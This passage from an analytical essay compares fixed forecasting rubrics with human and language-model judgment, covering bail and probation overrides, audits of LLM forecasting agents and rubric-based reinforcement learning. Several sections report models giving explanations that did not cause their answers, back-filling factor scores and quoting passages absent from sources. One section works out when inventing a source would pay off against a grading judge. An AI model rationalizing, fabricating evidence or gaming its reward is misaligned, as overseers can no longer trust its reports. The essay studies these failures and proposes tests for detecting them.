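| Officer's discretion | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All overrides | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Most of the lost accuracy came from the policy on sex offenders, under which officers moved 93% of them into the highest category. That policy is closer to a crude rule with one dominant factor than to an officer noticing something unusual about a particular man. The discretionary overrides also reduced accuracy, but by much less. A quarter of the explanations for them mentioned substance abuse, which the 15 factors already cover. Those officers were counting the same evidence twice, as a forecasting agent does when it multiplies the odds to account for news already reflected in the share price.

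Closer supervision might have prevented some rearrests, which would make a justified override look mistaken. Cohen and colleagues reply that the overall rearrest rate was 15.0% under both sets of categories, but it had to be, because both sets contain the same people. They also cite better evidence, a 2016 study of 58,524 federal cases in which people with overrides reoffended at about the same rate as others whom the tool had first put in the same category. Either the officers' extra concern was unfounded, or supervision happened to cancel the extra risk almost exactly.

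The pattern was similar in Canada. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) covers 40,539 cases from Ontario. Professionals overrode the score in 15.4% of them, and 94.1% of those changes were upward. The adjusted categories generally predicted reoffending less well than the originals. Most changes may be upward because officers can be blamed for leaving a dangerous person in a low category, while few people notice when a harmless person is supervised too closely.

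Some bail judges overrule risk scores well, but most in one large US city did not. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared each judge's results there with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random.

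The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for similar-looking defendants, so counting overrides would not have identified them. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, none of which the algorithm included. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a violent crime while on pretrial release.

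*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, that seems to contradict this. A judge saw the recommendation of a nine-factor risk tool in a random half or so of bail hearings. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of hearings where the judge had not seen it and 24.5% where the judge had, but seeing it did not make the judge more accurate. Following the tool in every case would have produced more errors than the judge made on missed court dates and on new violent crime, mainly by demanding cash bail from people who would have caused no trouble.

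The two studies measure different things. The Wisconsin recommendation depends on a cut-off for how much risk the county will accept, and a harsh cut-off leads to needless bail even if the tool ranks defendants well. Angelova and colleagues removed the effect of the cut-off by holding the release rate fixed. A judge can therefore make up for a badly placed cut-off without ranking defendants any better than the tool does. The same ambiguity arises when overrides improve on a forecasting rubric. If they help only because the rubric's probabilities are all too high, recalibration would be an easier fix.

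### What a small adjustment buys

A fixed rule helps only if people use it. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes avoided it, even when they had seen it make smaller mistakes than a human forecaster. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by the same researchers, tested whether giving people some control over the forecasts would make them more willing to use the algorithm.

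In one study, 288 people estimated how 20 real students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. Everyone could use a statistical model instead and knew that it missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose it. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and they adjusted its forecasts by only 4.7 percentiles on average. The forecasts of people who didn't see the model's differed from them by 18.7 percentiles.

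The people who could make adjustments were more accurate and earned larger bonuses, because more of them used the model. In a later experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues found that the size of the permitted adjustment did not affect how many people chose the model. Limited adjustments also gave better results over time than unlimited ones.

This finding is about people's willingness to use a formula, and a language model will follow one without any such concession. For models, the cap matters because it limits how much harm a false alarm can do while the designer is still learning how common false alarms are. In the Friday example, where one exception in six is genuine, a cap of 10 points would turn a large loss into a small gain.

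### Scores first, impression last

Another approach is to finish scoring before making an overall judgment. In the mid-1950s the Israeli army asked Daniel Kahneman to improve the interview it used to assign recruits to combat units. Interviewers had been forming a general impression of each recruit, and the army had found those impressions almost useless as predictions.

Kahneman, who had read Meehl's book, chose six traits, such as responsibility and sociability, and wrote factual questions about each. Interviewers had to score each trait from 1 to 5 before moving on to the next, and a formula would combine the scores. When the interviewers complained that he was turning them into robots, he told them, as a concession, to finish by closing their eyes, imagining the recruit as a soldier and giving an overall score.

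Kahneman reports in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that the sum of the six scores predicted commanders' later evaluations much better than the old impressions had. To his surprise, the closing impression did just as well as the sum, so he gave the two equal weight in the final formula.

It is less clear how much the impression added to the sum, because interviewers formed it straight after giving the six scores, so it probably overlapped heavily with them. If the impression and the sum each had a validity of 0.30 and they correlated 0.8, averaging them would give 0.32. The larger gain was in the impression itself, which went from almost useless to as good a predictor as the sum. Giving the scores first may not explain all of that improvement, since the new questions also gave interviewers better information.

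Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony turned the idea into a procedure for organisations in 2019, called the mediating assessments protocol. A board considering a takeover, for example, first lists the few assessments on which the decision depends. Different people then make each assessment separately, using facts and comparable cases. The board discusses the decision as a whole only after all the assessments are ready, with the ratings in front of it. It then makes the overall judgment itself, so there is no formula's answer to override.

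Psychologists who assess the risk of violence use a similar method called structured professional judgment. The best-known guide, the HCR-20, lists 20 factors covering a person's history, present mental state and future circumstances. The assessor rates each factor, then judges the overall risk to be low, moderate or high without adding up the ratings. One fact, such as a credible threat against a named person, can be enough to judge the risk high, and an equal-weight total would understate its importance.

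A 2009 meta-analysis by Karl Hanson and Kelly Morton-Bourgon compared three ways of predicting reoffending across 118 samples of sexual offenders (45,398 people). Formulas built from past data were the most accurate and unaided judgment was the least. Structured professional judgment, in which assessors score a set of factors before giving an overall opinion, fell in between. This suggests that scoring the factors first improves on an unstructured opinion, but that a good formula predicts better when there are enough past cases to build one.

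A language model can follow the same sequence by scoring each ceasefire factor in a separate request, then giving a probability in a final request that includes all the scores. In that final request, it can still invent an exceptional fact to justify overriding the rubric.

### Whether language models notice exceptions better

A model can read far more about each case than a probation officer can, which should help it find the broken leg. But it also finds more facts that look like exceptions, so *s* and *f* may rise together.

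Language models seem prone to the officers' mistake, since GPT-5.4 usually gave too much weight to AuditForecast's situational factors. Letting the model adjust the base probability by judgment made those forecasts slightly worse. In Murphy's replay of 80 questions, however, the model's judgment improved the starting forecasts a lot.

At least some of this difference comes from the quality of the starting probabilities. Many of AuditForecast's base probabilities came from a standard model of price movements, and little that an agent reads in an hour will improve on those. Murphy's replay started its questions about data series from 50%, so almost any relevant fact was worth acting on. In the override formula, *t* was already close to *p* for those AuditForecast questions, but often far from it for Murphy's data series questions.

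Market prices are the hardest starting point to improve on, because traders have usually read the same news. In a 2025 technical report, the hedge fund Bridgewater tested its AIA Forecaster on heavily traded prediction markets. The system was less accurate than the market price, but combining the two was more accurate than the price alone. A forecaster can be worse than a rule and still improve it, as long as the two make different errors. Suppose the price is typically off from an event's true probability by 10 percentage points and a model by 14, and their errors are unrelated. An average that weights the price at two thirds and the model at one third would typically be off by about 8 points. Replacing the price with the model's forecast whenever the model was confident would lose that benefit.

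Averaging several runs also dilutes exceptions. In Murphy's WorldAtlas question, the only run to notice the static maps was right, and averaging it with the other four made the forecast less accurate. But if only one in five such discoveries is genuine, giving each a fifth of the weight is about correct.

Results from courtrooms are older and less encouraging. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that a large language model from 2024 or earlier would have made more classification errors than the judge if it had made the Wisconsin bail decisions alone. This tests a model as a replacement for a judge, so it provides little evidence about whether current models can spot the rare case in which a score is wrong.

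A developer could measure that directly by taking files on past ceasefires and adding a decisive fact to some, such as a signed order to resume the offensive, and a vivid but irrelevant one to others, such as a general's angry interview about his memoirs. The share of files in the first group that lead the model to make a large change to its forecast is *s*, and the share in the second is *f*. She could then use the formula to find how rare exceptions would have to be before the overrides stopped being worthwhile.

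### What a fixed list leaves out

Some facts are missing from a rubric because nobody foresaw them. If the president who negotiated a truce dies in a plane crash in its second week, a rubric based on earlier ceasefires is unlikely to include that event. Other facts are in the rubric but don't have their usual meaning. Monitors usually leave because someone has attacked them, but they might also leave because both sides agree that the border no longer needs watching. The truce would lose points under the rubric in either case.

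Questions without past cases are harder still, because there may be no evidence even about whether each factor raises or lowers the probability. For the first ceasefire policed entirely by drones, a rubric can make a model consider both armies' incentives, but there are no past outcomes to show what probability its total score corresponds to, so the forecaster has little reason to defer to that score.

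For ordinary questions, a designer can keep the rule and still allow for facts it doesn't cover. After the rule produces a probability, the designer asks the model in a separate request whether any fact outside the list of factors would change the outcome by itself. The model must name the fact, cite a dated source and explain why no existing factor covers it. This check would have stopped many of the probation officers' overrides. The designer also caps how far the model can move the probability until there is a record of such changes to judge them by.

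Building that record takes many forecasts. Suppose the rule typically gives 70% in the cases that the model overrides, and the model gives 30%. Overriding improves the average score only if the event happens in fewer than half of those cases. If the true rate is 30%, the designer needs about 47 resolved overrides for an 80% chance of showing, at the 5% significance level, that the rate is below half. If the model overrides one forecast in ten, that takes about 470 questions. She can read the model's reasons well before then. A reason that keeps recurring and proving right belongs on the list, so that the model scores it for every truce and not only when a news story mentions it.

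## What a rubric lets an outsider check

A log of overrides is useful to outsiders as well as to the designer. An editor or regulator may want to know how a system reached a forecast of 30% before relying on it. Designers often call rubric forecasts auditable, which can mean four different things.

An outsider may be able to recompute the probability from the published scores, or dispute an input, for example by pointing out that the monitors have left. After the event, she may be able to trace a bad forecast to the step that went wrong. She may also be able to tell from the record what actually moved the forecast, and so which facts would have changed it.

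| Kind of forecast | Recompute the number | Dispute the inputs | Trace errors to a step | See what moved the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare probability | No | No | No | No |
| Reasoning, then a probability | No | Where the prose states facts | Rarely | Not reliably |
| Scored factors, model picks the total | No | Yes | Errors in scores, not in weighting | Not reliably |
| Scored factors, fixed rule | Yes | Yes | Yes, if each factor has a clear role | Only from the scores onward |

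With a fixed rule, the reader knows that the scores produced the probability. She still doesn't know why the model gave those scores.

### Recomputing and disputing a forecast

AuditForecast starts from a base probability, multiplies the odds by a factor for each new development, and reports these steps so that readers can check the arithmetic. In one report, the agent forecast whether the singer Olivia Dean would have more than 206 million streams in the last week of April 2026. It gave a base probability of 72%, multiplied the odds by 1.12 for radio success and publicity, and finished at 74%.

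The 72% is harder to reproduce. The agent estimated 149 million streams on Spotify for the week and assumed that the total across all services is typically 1.45 to 1.55 times the Spotify figure. Even 1.45 gives 216 million, well above the threshold of 206 million, which Dean did pass. A probability of 72% would require the ratio to have a standard deviation of about 0.20, far wider than the stated range, and the report mentions only "moderate variance". A reader can therefore object that the agent's own inputs imply a higher probability, or ask what else it was unsure about.

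Running the whole system again is a stricter check than redoing the arithmetic. Cao and colleagues did this five times for 50 Polymarket events. With GPT-5.4, the final probability for an event typically had a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points across runs. Of the factors that recurred, 14% raised the probability in some runs and lowered it in others.

### Tracing errors after the outcome

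A forecast can be easy to recompute without showing where it went wrong. In another experiment, Cao and colleagues told the agent to list its evidence, weight each item and combine the weights in any way. It almost always started from 50% and added the weights, as in 0.50 − 0.13 = 0.37. The 50% had no justification, so after a bad forecast nobody can tell whether the fault lay in the starting point, the choice of evidence or the weights.

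AuditForecast's reports keep these parts separate, and Cao and colleagues used them to examine GPT-5.4's forecasts of share prices. For the base probability, 91.8% of the forecasts used the same kind of statistical model, differing mainly in whether they took volatility from option prices, past price movements or both. The base probabilities were more accurate than the market price with each of these sources, so the choice of source was not a serious fault.

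The factors had more problems. According to the audit, 73% of them pointed in the right direction and 66% had a multiplier of about the right size. Multipliers were overstated much more often than understated. The agent included 74% of the important factors it could have known about, but it sometimes found a fact and failed to use it. Only about half of its forecasts for 22 April 2026 had a factor for the ceasefire involving Iran, although that news was driving a broad market rally and often appeared in the agent's search summary.

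A language model that knew how each question had turned out judged the factors. It searched for what had happened after the forecast and marked a factor's direction correct if it matched the factor's later effect. Hindsight can distort such verdicts. Suppose a share has a 50% chance of closing above some price, and the agent rightly multiplies the odds by 0.78, which lowers the chance to about 44%. Whenever the share still closed above the price, a judge swayed by the result would call the factor wrong. The verdicts also aren't independent, because a rally that lifts most shares on one day makes most of that day's optimistic factors look right.

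An auditor could check the multipliers without relying on the judge by comparing them with the outcomes of many questions. She could then work out how much to shrink them, as Murphy did with his. However, AuditForecast's adjustments are small. In one group of forecasts, the factors moved the log-odds by 0.153 on average, enough to turn 50% into 54%. The auditor would need roughly 1,000 resolved questions to distinguish useful adjustments of that size from useless ones.

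An outsider can check for double counting without knowing the outcomes. Cao and colleagues used two stronger models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, to look for factors with the same underlying cause. Without AuditForecast's own overlap check, the double-counting rate was 12.7% according to both models. With the check, it was 5.8% according to GPT-5.6 and 8.7% according to Claude.

### Whether the scores explain the forecast

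These audits assume that the model used the factors as the report describes. It might instead have read the news, settled on 30% and chosen scores that produce 30%. The arithmetic would be correct and each score might look reasonable, but the table would misrepresent how the model reached its answer. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) uses the term "rationalization bias" for persuasive reasons that did not cause the verdict. AuditForecast can't rule out this bias, because a single agent sees the question at the start and carries out every stage.

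The most direct evidence comes from *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), which tested a small model trained to forecast. The researchers gave the model questions with news articles, then removed one article at a time. The model's stated probability moved by more than five points in 460 cases. In 107 of these (23%), the wording of its reasoning changed no more than it would between two runs on the same prompt.

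That 23% may be too high. Each probability was an average of three runs. If single runs have a standard deviation of seven points, two such averages will differ by more than five points nearly 40% of the time by chance, and in those cases there would be no influence for the model to mention. The model was also much more likely to mention fake evidence. When Sarfati and colleagues added a misleading article, the model relied on it without mentioning it on only 12 of 489 questions.

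They also made a larger version of the model answer without reasoning first. On 67% of the test questions, it gave the same answer that it usually gave after reasoning. Its stated confidence was almost the same either way, and reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. The model therefore made most of the decision before writing its explanation, though it could already have used the articles in its prompt.

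*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) tested two current models by deleting the evidence they cited. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra predicted whether clinical trials would be completed and quoted up to five passages from each trial's protocol in support. Deleting those passages changed DeepSeek's predictions only 1.4 times as much as deleting random passages, and GPT's 1.2 times as much. For 37% of the trials, DeepSeek's prediction did not change. Between 16% and 19% of the models' quotations were not in the protocol.

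Shen compared the models against a formula that adds up weights for clinical concepts found in the protocol. Deleting the passages behind the formula's five largest weights moved its predictions 2.6 times as much as random deletions did. On a second task, estimating the number of participants, the formula had no such advantage over the models, and all three ratios were between 1.8 and 1.9.

If the prediction doesn't change, it did not depend on the quoted passage. That doesn't prove the explanation false, since other passages may make the same point. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that a model may also ignore the text and answer from memory.

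Scoring factors separately may not solve the problem. In Freedman and Toni (2026), *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, small models chose between options described by four attributes, which for drugs were efficacy, safety, durability and adherence (how well patients keep taking the drug). A regression fitted to each model's choices, like Goldberg's models of clinicians, predicted its choices on new problems 80% of the time. The attribute that a model named as most important matched the one inferred from the regression 61% of the time, and so did its top-scoring attribute when it scored all four in a fresh conversation. Guessing would match about 25% of the time, so the stated reasons are informative. Some of the mismatches may come from errors in the regression.

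Larger models are not reliably better at reporting what influenced their answers. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tested whether eleven frontier models could report which of a user's suggestions had influenced their answers. Their balanced accuracy ranged from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.66. Training raised the balanced accuracy of a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, from 0.49 to 0.86. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models explained themselves more faithfully, but that prompts built around rationales made the explanations more like human ones and less faithful. A rubric carries a similar risk because it gives the model a list of reasons that people would find sensible.

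Reading a model's reasoning closely is little help in finding the steps that affected its answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted small models 50 times from each step of their mathematical reasoning to measure how much the step changed the chance of reaching the same answer. In one solution, two steps that looked almost identical both suggested that the model might have made a mistake, but one left the chance unchanged and the other raised it from 52% to 94%. Other language models that read the text were poor at identifying the steps that mattered, especially in correct solutions.

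### Tests for back-filled scores

An outsider who can run the system can test it without seeing inside the model, most simply by changing one input. In the ceasefire file, she could edit the reports so that the monitors have left, then rerun the forecast. The score for monitors should change, the other scores should stay about the same, and the probability should move by the amount the rule implies. If the noise between runs is like AuditForecast's, comparing five runs of each version gives about an 80% chance of detecting a change of seven or eight percentage points, and will often miss a smaller one.

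If all the scores fall together, they probably reflect a general impression. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this halo effect in essay grading. After allowing for real differences in quality, the models' scores for separate traits still correlated 0.26 on average, compared with 0.15 for trained human raters.

She could also have the model score the factors before it sees the question. An easier test is to ask one run whether the truce will hold and another whether it will collapse, since the factor scores should be the same in both. Or she could tell the model that an earlier forecaster said 20%, then repeat the run with 80%. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) gave graders random earlier scores and concluded that such scores compromise the graders' independence.

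Comparing the rubric's total with a separate holistic forecast is less conclusive. If the two always agree, the rubric may have captured the model's judgment, or the model may have adjusted the scores to match its forecast. Frequent gaps of ten points or more would at least show that the model isn't copying its holistic forecast into the rubric.

Repeated runs can reveal bending more directly. Suppose the base probability is fixed while three log multipliers each vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the model sets them independently, their sum has a standard deviation of 0.52, which moves a forecast of 37.5% by about 12 points. If the multipliers vary that much but the forecast moves by only two points, the model is probably adjusting them to offset one another and reach a number it has already chosen.

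A rubric can also be derived from holistic judgments after they are made. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, 2026) asked four models which of two essays was better and why, then used the answers to divide each essay's overall score among named qualities. The totals ranked the essays much as human graders did, with rank correlations from 0.77 to 0.92. The reasons were less informative. Predictions of whether a model would cite a quality were only 3% to 23% better when based on how far the winner led on that quality than when based on how often the model cited it in general, so the reasons partly reflected which qualities each model tended to cite for any essay.

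Developers with access to a model's internals have another option. Sarfati and colleagues trained a small classifier on the forecaster's internal activity to estimate whether its answer was correct. The classifier's estimates tracked changes in the forecast more closely than the written reasoning did (rank correlation 0.57 against 0.22). In the 107 cases where the reasoning showed no change, the estimate still moved in the right direction 78.5% of the time.

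### Gaming a published rubric

A published rubric shows interested parties which facts to change to move the forecast. In the earlier ceasefire example, a pullback of both armies doubles the odds that the truce will hold, raising the forecast from 23.1% to 37.5%. A government that wants lenders to return could stage a brief withdrawal to get the higher forecast. The multiplier came from past truces, when nobody withdrew to improve a score, so it would overstate how much a staged withdrawal improves the truce's chances.

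How often this would happen is unknown, and few people would bother unless the forecast affected money or policy. A designer can reduce the risk by choosing factors that are hard to fake, or by publishing the rubric only after the question resolves, though outsiders then can't dispute the inputs in time to affect the forecast.

### How readers respond to itemised explanations

People can also trust a detailed record more than they should. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports several experiments with 3,800 people, in which some participants saw how a simple model calculated its predictions and others saw only the predictions. People who saw a clear model with few factors were better at working out what it would predict, but no better at following it when that would have helped them. Seeing the formula also made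 people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes. The researchers suggest information overload as the reason.

Explanations can also discourage people from using what they know. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people predict hiring decisions with an AI's help. In the second half of the task, participants also saw each candidate's personality rating and were told that the AI could not. Those who saw only the AI's recommendation agreed with it 77.3% of the time, and those who also saw its full reasoning agreed 81.7%. The personality ratings raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points among those who saw only the recommendation and by 15.0 among those who also saw the reasoning. Like the broken leg in Meehl's example, the ratings were information the AI lacked, and seeing its reasoning made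 participants slightly less willing to use them.

Readers also look for the wrong signs of quality. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), whether an explanation quoted its source predicted with 70% accuracy which explanations people chose. How well the explanation reflected an understanding of the question was a better guide to whether the AI was right. Preferring explanations with quotations is risky, because Shen found that about one quotation in six was not in the source. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases where the AI's wrong suggestion differed from a person's first choice. Bar charts most often misled people with experience of AI (59.0%), and text most often misled people without it (73.3%).

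A published record helps only if someone checks it. *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that the more people trusted an AI fact-checker, the more they used its explanations (correlation 0.26) and the less they used the underlying evidence (−0.29).

Arguments on both sides may work better. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed people an AI's answers to difficult science and maths problems. Half of the answers were wrong. The table gives the share of answers people accepted, calculated from the published accuracy figures.

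| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but the effect was mostly on right answers. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by two. Showing arguments for and against was the only format that lowered acceptance of wrong answers. It did so by six points, which could be chance because each figure rests on fewer than 100 judgments. People judged 60.4% of the answers correctly whether they saw the full reasoning or the arguments on both sides.

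None of these experiments used a probability forecast built from scored factors. The closest equivalent experiment would give readers ceasefire forecasts with and without the factor table, include some forecasts with a serious scoring error, and measure how often readers noticed the error.

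## Training forecasters on rubrics or on outcomes

A developer can also use a rubric during training to grade a model's practice forecasts. These rubrics usually list working habits, like checking where a claim came from, rather than facts about a particular event such as a ceasefire. The grades serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each task several times and a training program makes attempts like the best-rewarded ones more likely.

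An alternative to training on rubrics is to reward each forecast by its Brier score once the event resolves. Outcomes are what matter, but any single outcome involves a lot of luck. Suppose a truce has a 70% chance of holding, and the model says 70% in one attempt and 50% in another. The 70% forecast is better, but it has a 30% chance of getting the worse score because the truce might collapse. A developer would need about 165 such questions to have an 80% chance of showing, at the 5% significance level, that the 70% forecasts are better.

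Outcomes also arrive late, whereas a rubric can be used to grade each step separately within minutes. The risk is that forecasts with good grades won't be more accurate.

### The SEIPH rubric

In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained a forecasting agent called DeepForecaster in two stages. It first imitated example runs, then went through reinforcement learning in which every reward came from rubric grades. The agent works in segments. After each line of research, it updates a notebook with its current probabilities, evidence, past searches and remaining tasks, and the scaffold then deletes the raw search results. Another language model, GLM-5.2, grades each segment without access to the question's outcome, using a rubric called SEIPH that has five dimensions with three criteria each.

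| Dimension | What the three criteria cover |
|---|---|
| Search | Targets facts that could change the forecast; covers the main unknowns; stops when results repeat |
| Evidence | Traces claims to good sources; checks date and relevance; doesn't count linked reports as independent |
| Inference | Separates facts from guesses; considers rival outcomes; explains how the evidence leads to the outcome |
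| Probability | Ranks the options as the evidence does; anchors the number; updates in proportion to new evidence |
| History | Keeps the notebook true to the findings; preserves conflicts and doubts; leaves a usable summary |

GLM-5.2 scores each of the 15 criteria 0, 1 or 2. The reward is the average of the five dimension scores, which equals the total divided by 30. Equal weights lose little accuracy when every factor is known to predict the outcome, but the team did not test whether each criterion does. Only one criterion mentions base rates, and it is worth at most 2 of the 30 points. A forecast can satisfy it equally well with a market price or a breakdown into scenarios.

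A segment's reward is −1 if the judge finds an invented fact, a distorted notebook, a shift to a different question or date, a leaked outcome or an invalid set of probabilities. A segment with 24 of 30 points would drop from 0.8 to −1, equivalent to losing 54 points. But if inventing a source would lift a segment from 0.6 to 0.8 when undetected, it still raises the expected reward if the judge catches it less than one time in nine.

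### What the training changed

The team started with Qwen3.6, an open model with 35 billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate 4,730 example segments, which taught it to use the notebook. They then trained it on SEIPH rewards with 680 questions, using two reinforcement-learning algorithms. GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the rewards of other attempts at the same question, and PPO compares it with the reward predicted by a second network. The table gives Brier scores.

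| Forecaster | ForecastBench, 229 questions | Polymarket, 126 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3.6, plain search agent | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| Untrained Qwen3.6 with the notebook | Not reported | 0.193 |
| After imitating examples | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| After SEIPH training with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| After SEIPH training with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.184 | 0.205 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.175 | 0.172 |
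| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.199 | 0.153 |
| Market price at the deadline | Not reported | 0.134 |

The notebook, imitation stage and rubric stage together improved Qwen3.6 a great deal, but the rubric's share varies. On Polymarket, the notebook and imitation stage produced a gain of 0.059. SEIPH training, the rubric stage, added 0.015 with PPO, for a total of 0.074, and 0.002 with GRPO. A gap of about 0.02 on 126 questions could be chance if two models' forecasts typically differ by 15 percentage points. On ForecastBench, the rubric stage with PPO added 0.041, which is harder to attribute to chance.

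The larger models had the same web tools but not the notebook, which by itself improved the untrained Qwen3.6 by 0.028. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, trailed DeepForecaster by only 0.006 on Polymarket and might have beaten it with the same scaffold.

The market price beat every model, even though the agents could look up prices. In one published run, the agent found a high Polymarket price and correctly raised its forecast from 4% to 94%. Overall, though, DeepForecaster must have lost accuracy when it departed from the market price, although the prices it saw may have been older than those used in the comparison.

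The rubric's effect also depended on the scaffold. When the team applied the same rubric to the plain search agent, with one grade for the whole run, GRPO improved the agent's Polymarket score from 0.221 to about 0.162, while PPO worsened it to about 0.238. PPO did better than GRPO only with the notebook. The team credits the notebook's segments, which let the judge grade smaller pieces of work, but that doesn't explain why GRPO gained so much without them.

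More research did not always help the trained agents either. On ForecastBench, the GRPO version's average confidence rose from 69.8% at its first notebook entry to 74.9% at its last, while its Brier score worsened from 0.176 to 0.183. This resembles, on a smaller scale, the pattern in Oskamp's judges, who grew more confident with more information but barely more accurate.

### The missing comparison

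The paper's results support the claim that SEIPH training can improve a forecaster, at least with PPO and the notebook. But the paper doesn't compare against a version trained on outcomes, so the results can't show that grading the process works better than rewarding accuracy. They also can't show that these 15 criteria work better than some other list.

To justify a rubric, the team hand-checked 150 runs by leading agents on 30 Polymarket questions for faults such as overstated evidence. Runs with faults picked the right side about as often as runs without them. The team concludes that outcomes can't reveal bad reasoning. But the faults may do little harm to accuracy, in which case removing them would make forecasts neater but no better. With only 30 questions, the result could also be due to chance.

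The paper also proves that grading each segment can give a less noisy training signal than the final outcome while pushing the model in the same direction on average. The proof assumes that a segment's grade equals how much the segment raised the expected final reward. SEIPH's grades don't measure that, since a careful segment that finds nothing new can earn full marks. The proof extends to grades that are slightly wrong, but the paper doesn't estimate how wrong SEIPH's are. Correlating the training runs' grades with their Brier scores would be a simple check, now that the training questions have resolved.

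The team's worry about delay is more justified. Its agent searches the live web, so it could find the answer to any question that had already resolved. The team's own questions resolved three to seven days after the forecast, and one pass through the 680 questions took 136 updates. Waiting a week for outcomes before each update would have taken more than two and a half years.

### Training on outcomes

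Developers can avoid waiting for outcomes by giving the model old questions and only the news published before a cut-off date. Benjamin Turtel and several co-authors were training forecasters on outcomes in 2025. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 resolved questions and tested it on 965 others, with horizons of 7 to 90 days. The model reads supplied articles and cannot search, so it can't look up the result.

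For each training question, the model makes eight forecasts, and the program compares each one's score with the average of the eight. If forecasts for a truce range from 20% to 60% and the truce holds, training favors the 60% forecast, even if 20% was the sounder judgment. Over thousands of questions, such errors should largely cancel out.

Turtel and colleagues compared five scoring rules as rewards. All five are "proper", meaning that they reward honest probabilities, as the Brier score does. They differ in how they penalize errors. The logarithmic rule penalizes confident mistakes most heavily, Beta(2,8) puts most weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) puts most weight near 50%. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies, and ranking is the chance that an event that happened had a higher forecast than one that didn't.

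| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error, points | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | 11.0 | 0.725 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 4.3 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 5.7 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 5.4 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 4.5 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 9.5 | 0.737 |

Events happened in 28.5% of the test questions, so giving every question that probability would produce a Brier score of 0.204. The untrained model did only a little better, and every reward improved it. The choice among the better scoring rules hardly affected the Brier score. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times with the logarithmic and Brier rewards, the Brier-trained models scored from 0.1635 to 0.1682. The logarithmic reward did slightly better on average, whereas the Brier reward had done better in the main experiment.

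Much of the gain may be possible without training. Turtel and colleagues estimate that about three fifths of the improvement from the logarithmic and Brier rewards came from removing bias, meaning forecasts that were too high or too low on average. Recalibration is designed to fix that, but they did not compare it with training. Taking the median of five forecasts from the untrained model improved its score to 0.179, a third of the improvement from the Brier reward. But training with the Brier reward also made the model somewhat better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, which recalibration can't do.

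An outcome reward also does not constrain the written reasoning, which can change during training. The average answer length ranged from 363 tokens (short pieces of text) with the spherical reward to 2,692 with Beta(8,8), although no reward depended on length. This kind of training does nothing to make the reasoning easier for a reader to check.

### A rubric chosen by results

Echo, a forecasting system from the company UniPat AI, combines the two approaches. According to Machine Heart's *Echo*, language models propose rubrics scored from 1 to 5, such as one for how well an analysis combines several causes. A separate search for each subject, such as politics or sport, then refines the rubrics until ranking models by rubric score gives an order as close as possible to ranking them by forecasting record. This answers the main objection to SEIPH, since the search keeps only criteria that correlate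 with accuracy.

The search can also find a rubric that matches the models' true order only by luck. UniPat's leaderboard covered 12 models in March 2026. If the search used only those 12, the best of 100 rubrics unrelated to accuracy would typically have a rank correlation of about 0.7 with the true order. The important test is whether a rubric still predicts accuracy for models and questions that the search didn't use. Neither Machine Heart nor UniPat's press release reports such a test, or the score of a version of the model trained without the rubrics.

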